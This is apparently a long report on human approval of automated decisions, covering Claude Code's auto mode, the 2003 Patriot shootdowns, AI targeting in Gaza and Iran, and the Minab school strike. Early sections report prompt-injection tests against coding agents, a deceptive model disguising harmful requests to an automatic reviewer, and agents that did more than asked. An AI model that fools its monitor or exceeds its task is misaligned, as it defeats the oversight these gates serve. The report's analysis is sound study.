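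The same announcement also covers attempts to plant malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. The success rate was only 0.09% with the checks switched off, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the screening's effect.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans. A later version extended it to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

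### Which steps should wait for a person

The best argument for having a person approve every step is that they can notice a danger nobody anticipated. A sandbox protects only what someone thought to put outside it, and an automatic reviewer checks for the kinds of harm its instructions describe. Anthropic concedes that for a user who reads every request carefully, switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and that a deceptive model could make a harmful request look harmless.

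Few people can read that carefully for long. At one minute per action, reviewing all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example would take about 167 hours, compared with 12 hours for the 720 that left the sandbox and seven minutes for the seven denials. A team could spend 12 hours on work that matters enough, but nobody will spend 167. The testers' results suggest that if an organization asks for full review anyway, reviewers will stop reading the prompts.

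The seven minutes cover only what the automatic reviewer has already caught. Any dangerous action among the 713 approvals would go ahead without a person seeing it. An organization that relies on automatic screening could estimate how much the screening misses by having someone read a random sample of the approvals, which would take little time.

People seem to engage with approval prompts when the question is worth answering. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of these rejections must be about design preferences rather than danger, but a user who asks for a different design has at least read the plan. Even so, approving a plan can't replace limits on the individual steps. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked.

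The wording and scope of a prompt matter too. A user deciding whether to approve a database command needs to know that it will delete 1,200 live records and when the last backup ran, which may not be clear from the command itself. "Always allow" can be safer if it covers less. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a design in which the choice applied only within a boundary, such as one folder or one company's email addresses. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompts, where "Always Allow" gave unrestricted use of a tool.

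On this evidence, fewer gates are better as long as enforced limits cover the steps that no longer have one. An agent can work freely on development data, where mistakes are easy to reverse, and a person approves the change before it reaches production. Payments, publication and the deletion of live data should also require a person's approval under the rule of denying some actions, allowing others and asking about the rest. This arrangement depends on most steps being reversible. When hardly any are, as in approving military targets, few steps can skip approval, and the remaining way to avoid overloading reviewers is to accept fewer cases.

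A permission set in advance can also stop fitting the situation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who found this problem when they analyzed 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents. For example, a rule that lets an agent delete temporary files becomes unsafe if someone stores the only copy of a dataset among them. Using preset permissions to reduce prompts therefore adds the work of keeping those permissions up to date.

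The US Department of War now requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical software functions. The requirement is in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that the department's chief information officer approved on 31 August and that took effect on 8 September. The instruction treats all AI-generated code as unverified input, which must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. Development teams remain accountable for the result and must record which models they used.

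The instruction governs how the department builds software, so its gate comes before deployment. It doesn't cover whether a commander may act on the finished software's recommendations. It lets reviewers focus on the changes most likely to cause harm, but its section on AI sets no limit on how much code one person may approve in a day. Reviewers who face hundreds of AI-generated changes could develop the same habits as Claude Code's users.

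Teams also have to recognize which changes are safety-critical, and that isn't always obvious from the code. For example, the Waymo update that led cars to pass stopped school buses changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior.

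## The Patriot missile battery errors of 2003

In March 2003, the crew of a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait had about one minute to decide whether an object on the screen was a missile heading for their radar. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents. Patriot's software followed rules programmed by engineers and did not use machine learning, but its operators, much like people who supervise AI recommendations, had to notice when a machine that was usually right had made a mistake.

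### From radar track to launch

CSIS's *Patriot*, a think tank's profile of the system, lists a battery's main parts as a radar, a control station and several launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes four stages between detection and interception:

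1. The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.
2. The operators add information from outside the battery, such as where friendly aircraft are flying.
3. The operators apply the rules of engagement, and the battery fires or holds fire.
4. If it fires, the operators can still abort the missile in flight.

The software classifies an object by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with programmed criteria. One criterion is whether the object answers an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal. The battery sends the signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted version of IFF, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1.

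The battery has a gate before launch only in semi-automatic mode, where it can't fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The difference matters most when operators are confused or late, because in automatic mode the battery will fire if they do nothing.

Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more air traffic to mistake for a missile. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. The Army began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for people to control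 each step of an interception. Hawley writes that the Army came home with unwarranted trust in automatic mode.

### The loss of the Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry into the first incident. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. Soon after its pilot began the descent, the Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The battery challenged the track and got no reply. The crew launched in self-defense and hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet.

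Because the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, they were so broad that a jet starting its descent met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the classification and the launch, but the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had found the equipment working before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The Board found no firm evidence that the equipment responded to any challenge during the mission. Mode 1 might have served as a backup, but the battery had not loaded the codes.

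An aircraft with a broken identification friend or foe (IFF) system does not reply to an IFF query, and neither does a missile. The Patriot software counted the lack of a reply as evidence that a target was hostile, so repeating the query could not expose the error. The crew needed evidence from another source, such as a flight plan or another radar.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It also thought the poor connections might have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

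The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had trained mainly on generic threats, and less on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms.

The Board named eight contributory factors and found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement. The Tornado had also followed the published speed and height for returning aircraft. The Board noted that a procedure that accounted for the Patriots' positions and likely lines of fire might have routed the Tornado differently.

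### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they improvised by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for a possible launch, and either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, bringing the launchers to ready also fired the interceptor. Hawley says the interceptor then turned on its own seeker, found no missile, and homed in on a nearby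 F/A-18. Its pilot, Lt. Nathan White, died.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the command's summary as saying that staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor and therefore ordered the battery to launch status, which suggests that they intended to fire. On either account, the order removed the last obstacle to firing at a target that did not exist.

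Central Command also found that two batteries had reported the missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, both reports came from the same fault, and the second did not confirm the first.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had followed their training. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted.

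Between the two losses, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy system and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

### A battlefield full of friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The table compares these and other conditions with those the system and its crews were prepared for.

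| | Prepared for | Encountered in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic | Heavy missile attacks | Nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly sorties |
| Anti-radiation missiles | Every type available worldwide | A narrower Iraqi threat, and a descending jet that fit the criteria |
| Identification | Working IFF and loaded codes | A hidden fault in the aircraft and no Mode 1 codes in the battery |
| Communications | Voice and data links to headquarters | A radio relay through another battery |
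| Radar tracks | Real objects | A false missile track, probably from interference |
| Operators' decisions | Routine drills | Ambiguous tracks and about a minute to judge them |

The ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles matters even if the software's error rate stays the same. If the system engages every missile,

share of engagements that are mistakes = friendly flights × error rate ÷ (friendly flights × error rate + missiles)

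US Patriot units mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about 0.005%. Because they engaged only nine real missiles, those two mistakes made up 18% of their 11 engagements. If the same error rate applied to a battle with 100 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, only about one engagement in 2,000 would be a mistake. The real rate would vary with the type of aircraft, the route and the number of radars nearby, but an error rate that is acceptable under missile attack can be too high in crowded friendly airspace. Testing therefore has to cover the mix of traffic as well as each kind of target.

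The transponder fault was hidden, but a simple check could have shown that the battery had no Mode 1 codes and no direct link to headquarters. The Army could have required stronger evidence before a battery in that state fired at a suspected anti-radiation missile. An input check in a present-day air-defense adviser could detect similar conditions.

Other problems had appeared in tests before the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem in software upgrades and the Army did not include it in operator training. The Defense Science Board similarly complained that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. People already knew about these problems, so better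 detection of unfamiliar inputs would not have solved them. Approval to keep using the system should have depended on fixing them or restricting how crews used it.

### Why the operators didn't stop the launches

The operators were supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Hawley argues that the designers never worked out exactly what this would involve or whether people could do it. They automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. The Army then put inexperienced people in important crew positions and trained them mainly in set routines. Its board of inquiry criticized using such a lethal system with crews "trained to such a limited standard".

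*Machine Failing* argues that operators with more training and experience probably couldn't have reduced the risk substantially, because the identification problems left them too little time and information to overrule the system. It places more blame on how the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, followed a fixed sequence from requirements to testing, so operators could give feedback only when it was too late to change the basic design.

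The Tornado case supports parts of both arguments. A Patriot crew with more practice at recognizing false alarms might have waited a few more seconds, and the Board thought a delay would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown. But if the Tornado had really been a missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. Working communications would have given them a reason to wait. In the F/A-18 case, someone who remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode could have prevented the launch, but so could a control with separate settings for "prepare" and "fire".

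### New rules and a new control

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without specific approval from its own controllers. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign, and no more ballistic missiles arrived that it needed to stop. The absence of further friendly-fire losses is therefore little evidence of how well the new gate worked, and the harm its delay might have caused remained unknown. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

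The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls: unreliable IFF, poor sharing of information between air-defense systems, and an operating approach that left too much to automation. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also called for fixing Mode 4 and creating safe return corridors for aircraft. Corridors could protect an aircraft whose IFF has failed if the pilot keeps to the route and battery crews know where the route is.

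The Army later replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley explains that operators using this setting must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. This prevents automatic launches while keeping the launchers ready, but it doesn't help the operator determine whether the track is real.

British commanders recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after takeoff and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The RAF already had procedures for flying without IFF, but the Tornado's crew would have needed to know about the failure to use them.

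### The missiles that Patriot stopped

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Arms Control Association reports that the newest interceptor, PAC-3, accounted for two of the nine, so older types accounted for the other seven.

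Patriot could have faced harder targets in 2003. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) cites the defense analyst Victoria Samson, who pointed out that Iraq's missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and that Patriot failed to stop low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but added that they were somewhat demanding to intercept because they had a short range and had to be hit at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

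In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. According to *Machine Failing*, the cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long.

Slow approval did not cause the 28 deaths at Dhahran, but the death toll can help estimate when the risk from a gate's delay would outweigh its benefit. Suppose that a stricter gate in 2003 had prevented both friendly-fire losses and saved three lives. If a missile that got through killed 28 people, the gate would, on average, have led to more deaths than it prevented if the delay created more than about an 11% chance of one such hit during the war. Dhahran was an unusually deadly strike, so the acceptable risk might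 be higher, but the calculation explains why commanders might accept some risk of error in return for speed.

This argument is much stronger for ballistic missiles than for the kind of decision that killed the Tornado's crew. All nine successful engagements were against ballistic missiles, so they provide no evidence that fast self-defense against anti-radiation missiles saved anyone. The Army could have required more evidence before firing at a suspected anti-radiation missile without slowing the defense against ballistic missiles. That requirement would have put the battery at some risk, because a real anti-radiation missile could have arrived while the crew was checking.

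### Hawley on supervising automation

Hawley distinguishes between *in-the-loop* control, where people make most of the decisions, and *on-the-loop* control, where they monitor a machine and intervene when needed. On-the-loop work looks easier but can be harder to do well. The Army general who asked for Hawley's review described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator with little to do has to stay alert for hours, then understand an unfamiliar problem in seconds.

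People also become less practiced at decisions that a machine normally makes for them. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is formally in. Patriot operated under a requirement for "positive human control", similar to the one in later US rules on autonomous weapons. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the Patriot requirement met by little more than having someone at the controls.

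In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. After the war, one of the investigators told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. But Hawley says that specialists in his field can predict only what kinds of errors automation will cause, not when they will happen or how many there will be.

He doesn't oppose automation, and argues that a crew facing a large missile attack would be overwhelmed if it had to approve every shot. He advises letting crews learn from experience when to trust the system, training them on difficult cases, and letting designers revise the system as they see how people use it. The Defense Science Board also recommended practice with confusing scenarios that contain surprises.

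The Army has followed some of this advice. Crews now learn to question the system's classifications, and their training includes incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of upgraded software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

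## AI target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

Patriot crews had about a minute to decide because they believed a missile was coming at them. In Gaza and Iran, software helped staff propose people and buildings as targets, many of them chosen well before a strike, which should leave more time for checking. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, as saying that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack. But officials in both wars described rushed reviews.

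### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used two publicly known recommendation systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender, by most accounts, rates people. The military has said that the Gospel recommends targets to an analyst, and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification. A match is good evidence for the recommendation only if the analyst identified the target before seeing what the system recommended.

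Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said AI had helped it produce 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. The military had previously produced about 50 a year.

Most of the public detail about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom Yuval Abraham interviewed for *Lavender* (2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to the officers, the process went roughly like this:

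1. The software compared surveillance data on Gaza's residents with data on known militants and gave each person a score from 1 to 100.
2. Commanders set the score above which a person counted as a suspected militant.
3. An officer briefly checked the person the software had marked.
4. Other software signaled when that person entered the family home, where the military could then attack.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account.

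| | What the officers said | The Israeli military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence; the military does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one |
| Errors | A check of a sample found that about 10% of those marked were not militants | The database is not a list of people approved for attack |
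| Review time | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and over 100 for some senior commanders | The military assesses each strike and does not attack if it expects excessive civilian harm |

Neither side has published records that would settle the matter. The officers described what they did or saw, while the military, in its reply on review time, described what its rules require. Both accounts could be accurate if staff did not follow the rules.

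If the officers are right, the check would have caught few mistakes. Confirming that a target is a man would catch cases where the software had marked a woman, but not where it had marked the wrong man, so spending longer on it would hardly help. A 10 percent error rate across the list of 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the sample's error rate may not hold for the whole list.

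### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven identified possible targets and moved them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Stanley said this work had previously required eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

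Traditionally, a target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and weapons crews. They establish whether it is legitimate, estimate the harm to civilians, and choose the weapon and the time of the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced some of this work from hours to minutes.

Retired general Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the US bombing of Iran in 2025, said that Central Command had built a system that could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used it again in 2026. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, Maven ran Anthropic's Claude during the war and helped generate and prioritize targets. These accounts do not include an error rate for Maven's recommendations or the number that reviewers rejected. Kurilla's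 figure measures the speed of the process and does not show how well anyone checks the targets.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Reuters reported that an initial internal military investigation found US forces were likely responsible, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

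The Pentagon has not released its findings, so most of what is known about the target data comes from satellite images and unnamed officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

| Date | At the site or in US records |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the school and the base in one compound |
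| 2016–2017 | Images show a fence or wall between them and a separate entrance to the school |
| 2018 | Images show bright paint, a football field and play markings |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes changes at the site in a system separate from the main targeting database |
| December 2025 | Images show dozens of people, apparently playing in the schoolyard |
| 28 February 2026 | The main database still lists the site as an IRGC facility |

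Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the main database. Evidence that it was a school was therefore available, and at least one analyst had noticed the changes, but that analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets.

CNN reported in July that the targeting system had also contained warnings. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says the warnings marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. The records came from two databases, MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian summary of CNN's report, says staff needed a senior officer's approval to add a target with such a warning to the strike list. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead for the sake of speed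 and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Analysts were trying to update thousands of records before the war began. They started with mobile targets and those they considered most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that fixed sites like the school had lower priority and went largely unverified. This order made sense for protecting US forces. But a building's use can change, so an old record with correct coordinates can still be wrong about who is inside. Commanders could also have postponed strikes on unverified buildings more safely than strikes on missile launchers that might move or fire.

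Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that it later restored a handful of posts. Officials told Bloomberg that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review. Nobody can know whether one would have found the school, but it would have given someone a reason to look specifically for civilians.

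### What remains disputed

In September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's conclusion that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. In the mission's view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The White House attacked the council's record, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose.

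Accounts also differ on why the building looked like a target. Bloomberg's sources blame its old classification as an IRGC site. The UN mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, without adequately verifying it. Both could be true, because a report of a commander's presence would seem more plausible at a place listed in the database as a military facility. But the two problems would require different checks, because a recent image can reveal a school but may not show whether a particular person is inside.

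The age of the information is uncertain too. CNN's sources said the intelligence on many targets was more than ten years old. The New York Times, as cited by Bloomberg, reported that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from around 2019, after the wall and the football field had appeared.

No final count of the dead exists, and the published figures conflict.

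| Source of the figure | Total killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as reported by CNN | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Iranian state media, as reported by Gulf News | 168 | Most |
| Press TV, November 2026 | 168 | 123 |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |

The first total adds CNN's figures of 168 children and 14 teachers. Other sources give 168 as the total, so one version may have confused the number of children with the total. The Press TV figures come from Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet summarizing Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, so the figures are not independent of the Iranian government. The UN mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, at Minab and Lamerd. Gulf News reports 22 deaths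 at Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab and matches Amnesty's total.

### Whether AI contributed

The military's use of Maven and Claude elsewhere in the war is no evidence that either had a part in the Minab strike. When Lyngaas wrote about the subject for CNN in May 2026, it was still unclear whether AI had played any role. By mid-October, Bloomberg had published more specific claims from officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. The evidence differs for each possible role:

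- *Processing the target.* The officials said that staff processed the Minab site through Maven and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The Pentagon has not confirmed this publicly.
- *Relying on Maven to find errors.* The officials also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".
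- *Choosing the school.* Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school. Nor do the published accounts show that Claude handled this target.

The second claim matters most for the design of gates. If it is right, staff relied on Maven to check its inputs when, according to Palantir, the system was not meant to find faults in the data. Each side could then assume that the other had checked. Palantir has reportedly since added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. These functions would have needed access to the 2019 note or a recent image to find the contradiction at Minab.

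The wrong label could have occurred without AI. Straight Arrow News describes MARS as an AI-powered platform, but an ordinary database would have kept the same outdated entry. AI may have contributed indirectly by helping staff prepare more targets than they could verify. Showing this would require knowing how many targets staff would have approved without AI and how carefully they would have checked them.

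### Approvals that check little

A person can approve every target and still catch few errors. One reason is lack of time. War on the Rocks estimates 86 seconds per targeting decision in Iran by dividing 24 hours by a thousand strikes. That is the average interval between strikes, and nobody measured how long the reviews took. Several teams can work at once, and they can start before the war does. A better estimate is

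average time per target = review teams × hours available ÷ number of targets

Twenty teams reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 29 minutes for each. If a proper review took two hours, the military would need 84 teams working around the clock, or the same 20 teams could do the work in 100 hours, just over four days. For planned targets, the military could therefore start reviews earlier or attack fewer sites on the first day instead of adding many more teams.

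More time does little to help an approver who has no independent information. Someone who sees only a name, a score and a recommendation can confirm that the form is complete, but can't tell whether the software has the right person. Adding approvers doesn't solve this. Suppose five reviewers each catch half of all errors. About 3% of errors get past all five if they work from separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, but half get through if they all read the same summary and miss the same things.

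The person approving a strike may also never see the better options. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes software that picks one "best" target and filters out other targets, other explanations or the option of not striking. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander at least sees the alternatives. Training commanders to be more skeptical may reduce automation bias, but it won't show them options the software has removed.

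Talbert describes a training exercise in which AI monitored hotel cameras. A man left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The software did not recognize him and moved that camera's feed down its list. An analyst identified him by his uneven walk, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left, which gave the analyst a reason to rewind the saved footage. A single exercise can't show how often such filtering causes mistakes, and no public evidence shows that it did so at Minab.

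Talbert proposes four ways to protect independent judgment and keep alternatives visible:

- The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorizes the strike.
- Analysts should record their own judgment before they see the software's confidence score.
- The approver should state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria.
- Military doctrine should specify when software must show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty.

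None of these measures gives reviewers more time, and showing more options worsens the shortage by giving the approver more to read. Talbert accepts that some of the measures would be impractical in missile defense, where seconds matter, and that people under pressure will find ways around them. War on the Rocks also suggests using AI to challenge each recommendation. This could save time, but a second model that reads the same records can repeat the first one's mistake.

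### When the record itself is out of date

Stale data is a separate problem because it can pass even a thorough review. An approver with two hours, full access to the files and every alternative on the screen could still mistake a school for an IRGC building if the database lists it as one and the images on file predate the school. According to Bloomberg's sources, investigators found that people involved in the Minab process were highly confident that the site was an IRGC facility.

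Before a target is approved, staff need to connect the systems that hold relevant observations, check the age of each record and obtain new images where the record is too old. If CNN's account is right, part of this was already in place at Minab, where the system flagged some records as outdated and prompted for a senior officer's decision. The prompt worked like the soft warnings at Citigroup, which the trader could dismiss.

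A hard limit would have kept any fixed target with an old record off the strike list until someone had examined a recent image. On 28 February, this rule would have delayed attacks on many genuine military sites, because many records were more than ten years old. For most buildings, though, wrongly stopping a strike only delays it, whereas nobody can undo a strike on a school. A recent image would not settle every case, since some civilian uses are invisible from above, but at Minab the football field and play markings had been visible since 2018.

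### Who defers to an AI's advice

People may follow a wrong recommendation even when they have enough time and good information. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice attributed to an AI system, and others received advice attributed to a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterward.

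People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI showed automation bias, which leveled off among those with the most knowledge. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected their answers.

A short introduction to AI could therefore make reviewers more trusting without teaching them when the system fails. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake. Targeting officers have relevant training but work under deadlines and orders, so their bias could be weaker or stronger. A military could find out which by planting faulty recommendations in exercises, as Anthropic did with its testers' prompts.

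### "Humans make decisions"

The Pentagon says that people, not AI, decide whom to attack. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026. A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, in force since 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

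This position is important because it settles who is accountable. Without it, a commander could blame the software. But it doesn't describe what the person checked. In CNN's account of the school strike, human commanders decided to proceed despite the warnings, so Hegseth's statement could be true of Minab.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on 16 September. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A person with an approval button has the authority to stop a strike but may lack the time or information to know when they should. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university.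 No one from the Pentagon testified to explain how its reviews work in practice.

Better evidence of control would include how long reviewers spent on each target, what they could see, how many recommendations they rejected and how often they overrode warnings. Much of this evidence may already exist for Minab. Bloomberg's sources said investigators had examined targeting records, communications and computer logs.

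For several months, officials described the investigation as all but complete. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), from the Russian news site 72news.ru, still described the cause of the strike as undisclosed. A House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declared the investigation finished.

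## What military rules require, and where human judgment should come in

Officials told Bloomberg that the school at Minab became a target through Maven, software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on human judgment in the use of force, is about weapons, so recommendation software can influence whom the military attacks without going through the tests and approvals that the directive requires for an armed drone. Other US rules cover such software, but they are newer or less binding. People also disagree about whether a person should examine each recommendation as it arrives or set limits before the software starts work.

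### What Directive 3000.09 demands of a weapon

The Pentagon issued *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023 (Department of Defense, 2023). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the new version the first major update. The directive is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful, especially those that lead to unintended attacks.

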